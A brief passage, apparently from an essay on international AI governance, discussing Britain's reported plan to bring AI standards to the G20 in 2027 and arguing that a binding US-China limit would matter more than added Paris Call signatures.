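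Britain plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China. A binding limit that both countries accepted would matter more to AI Impacts' argument than dozens of new signatures on the Paris Call.
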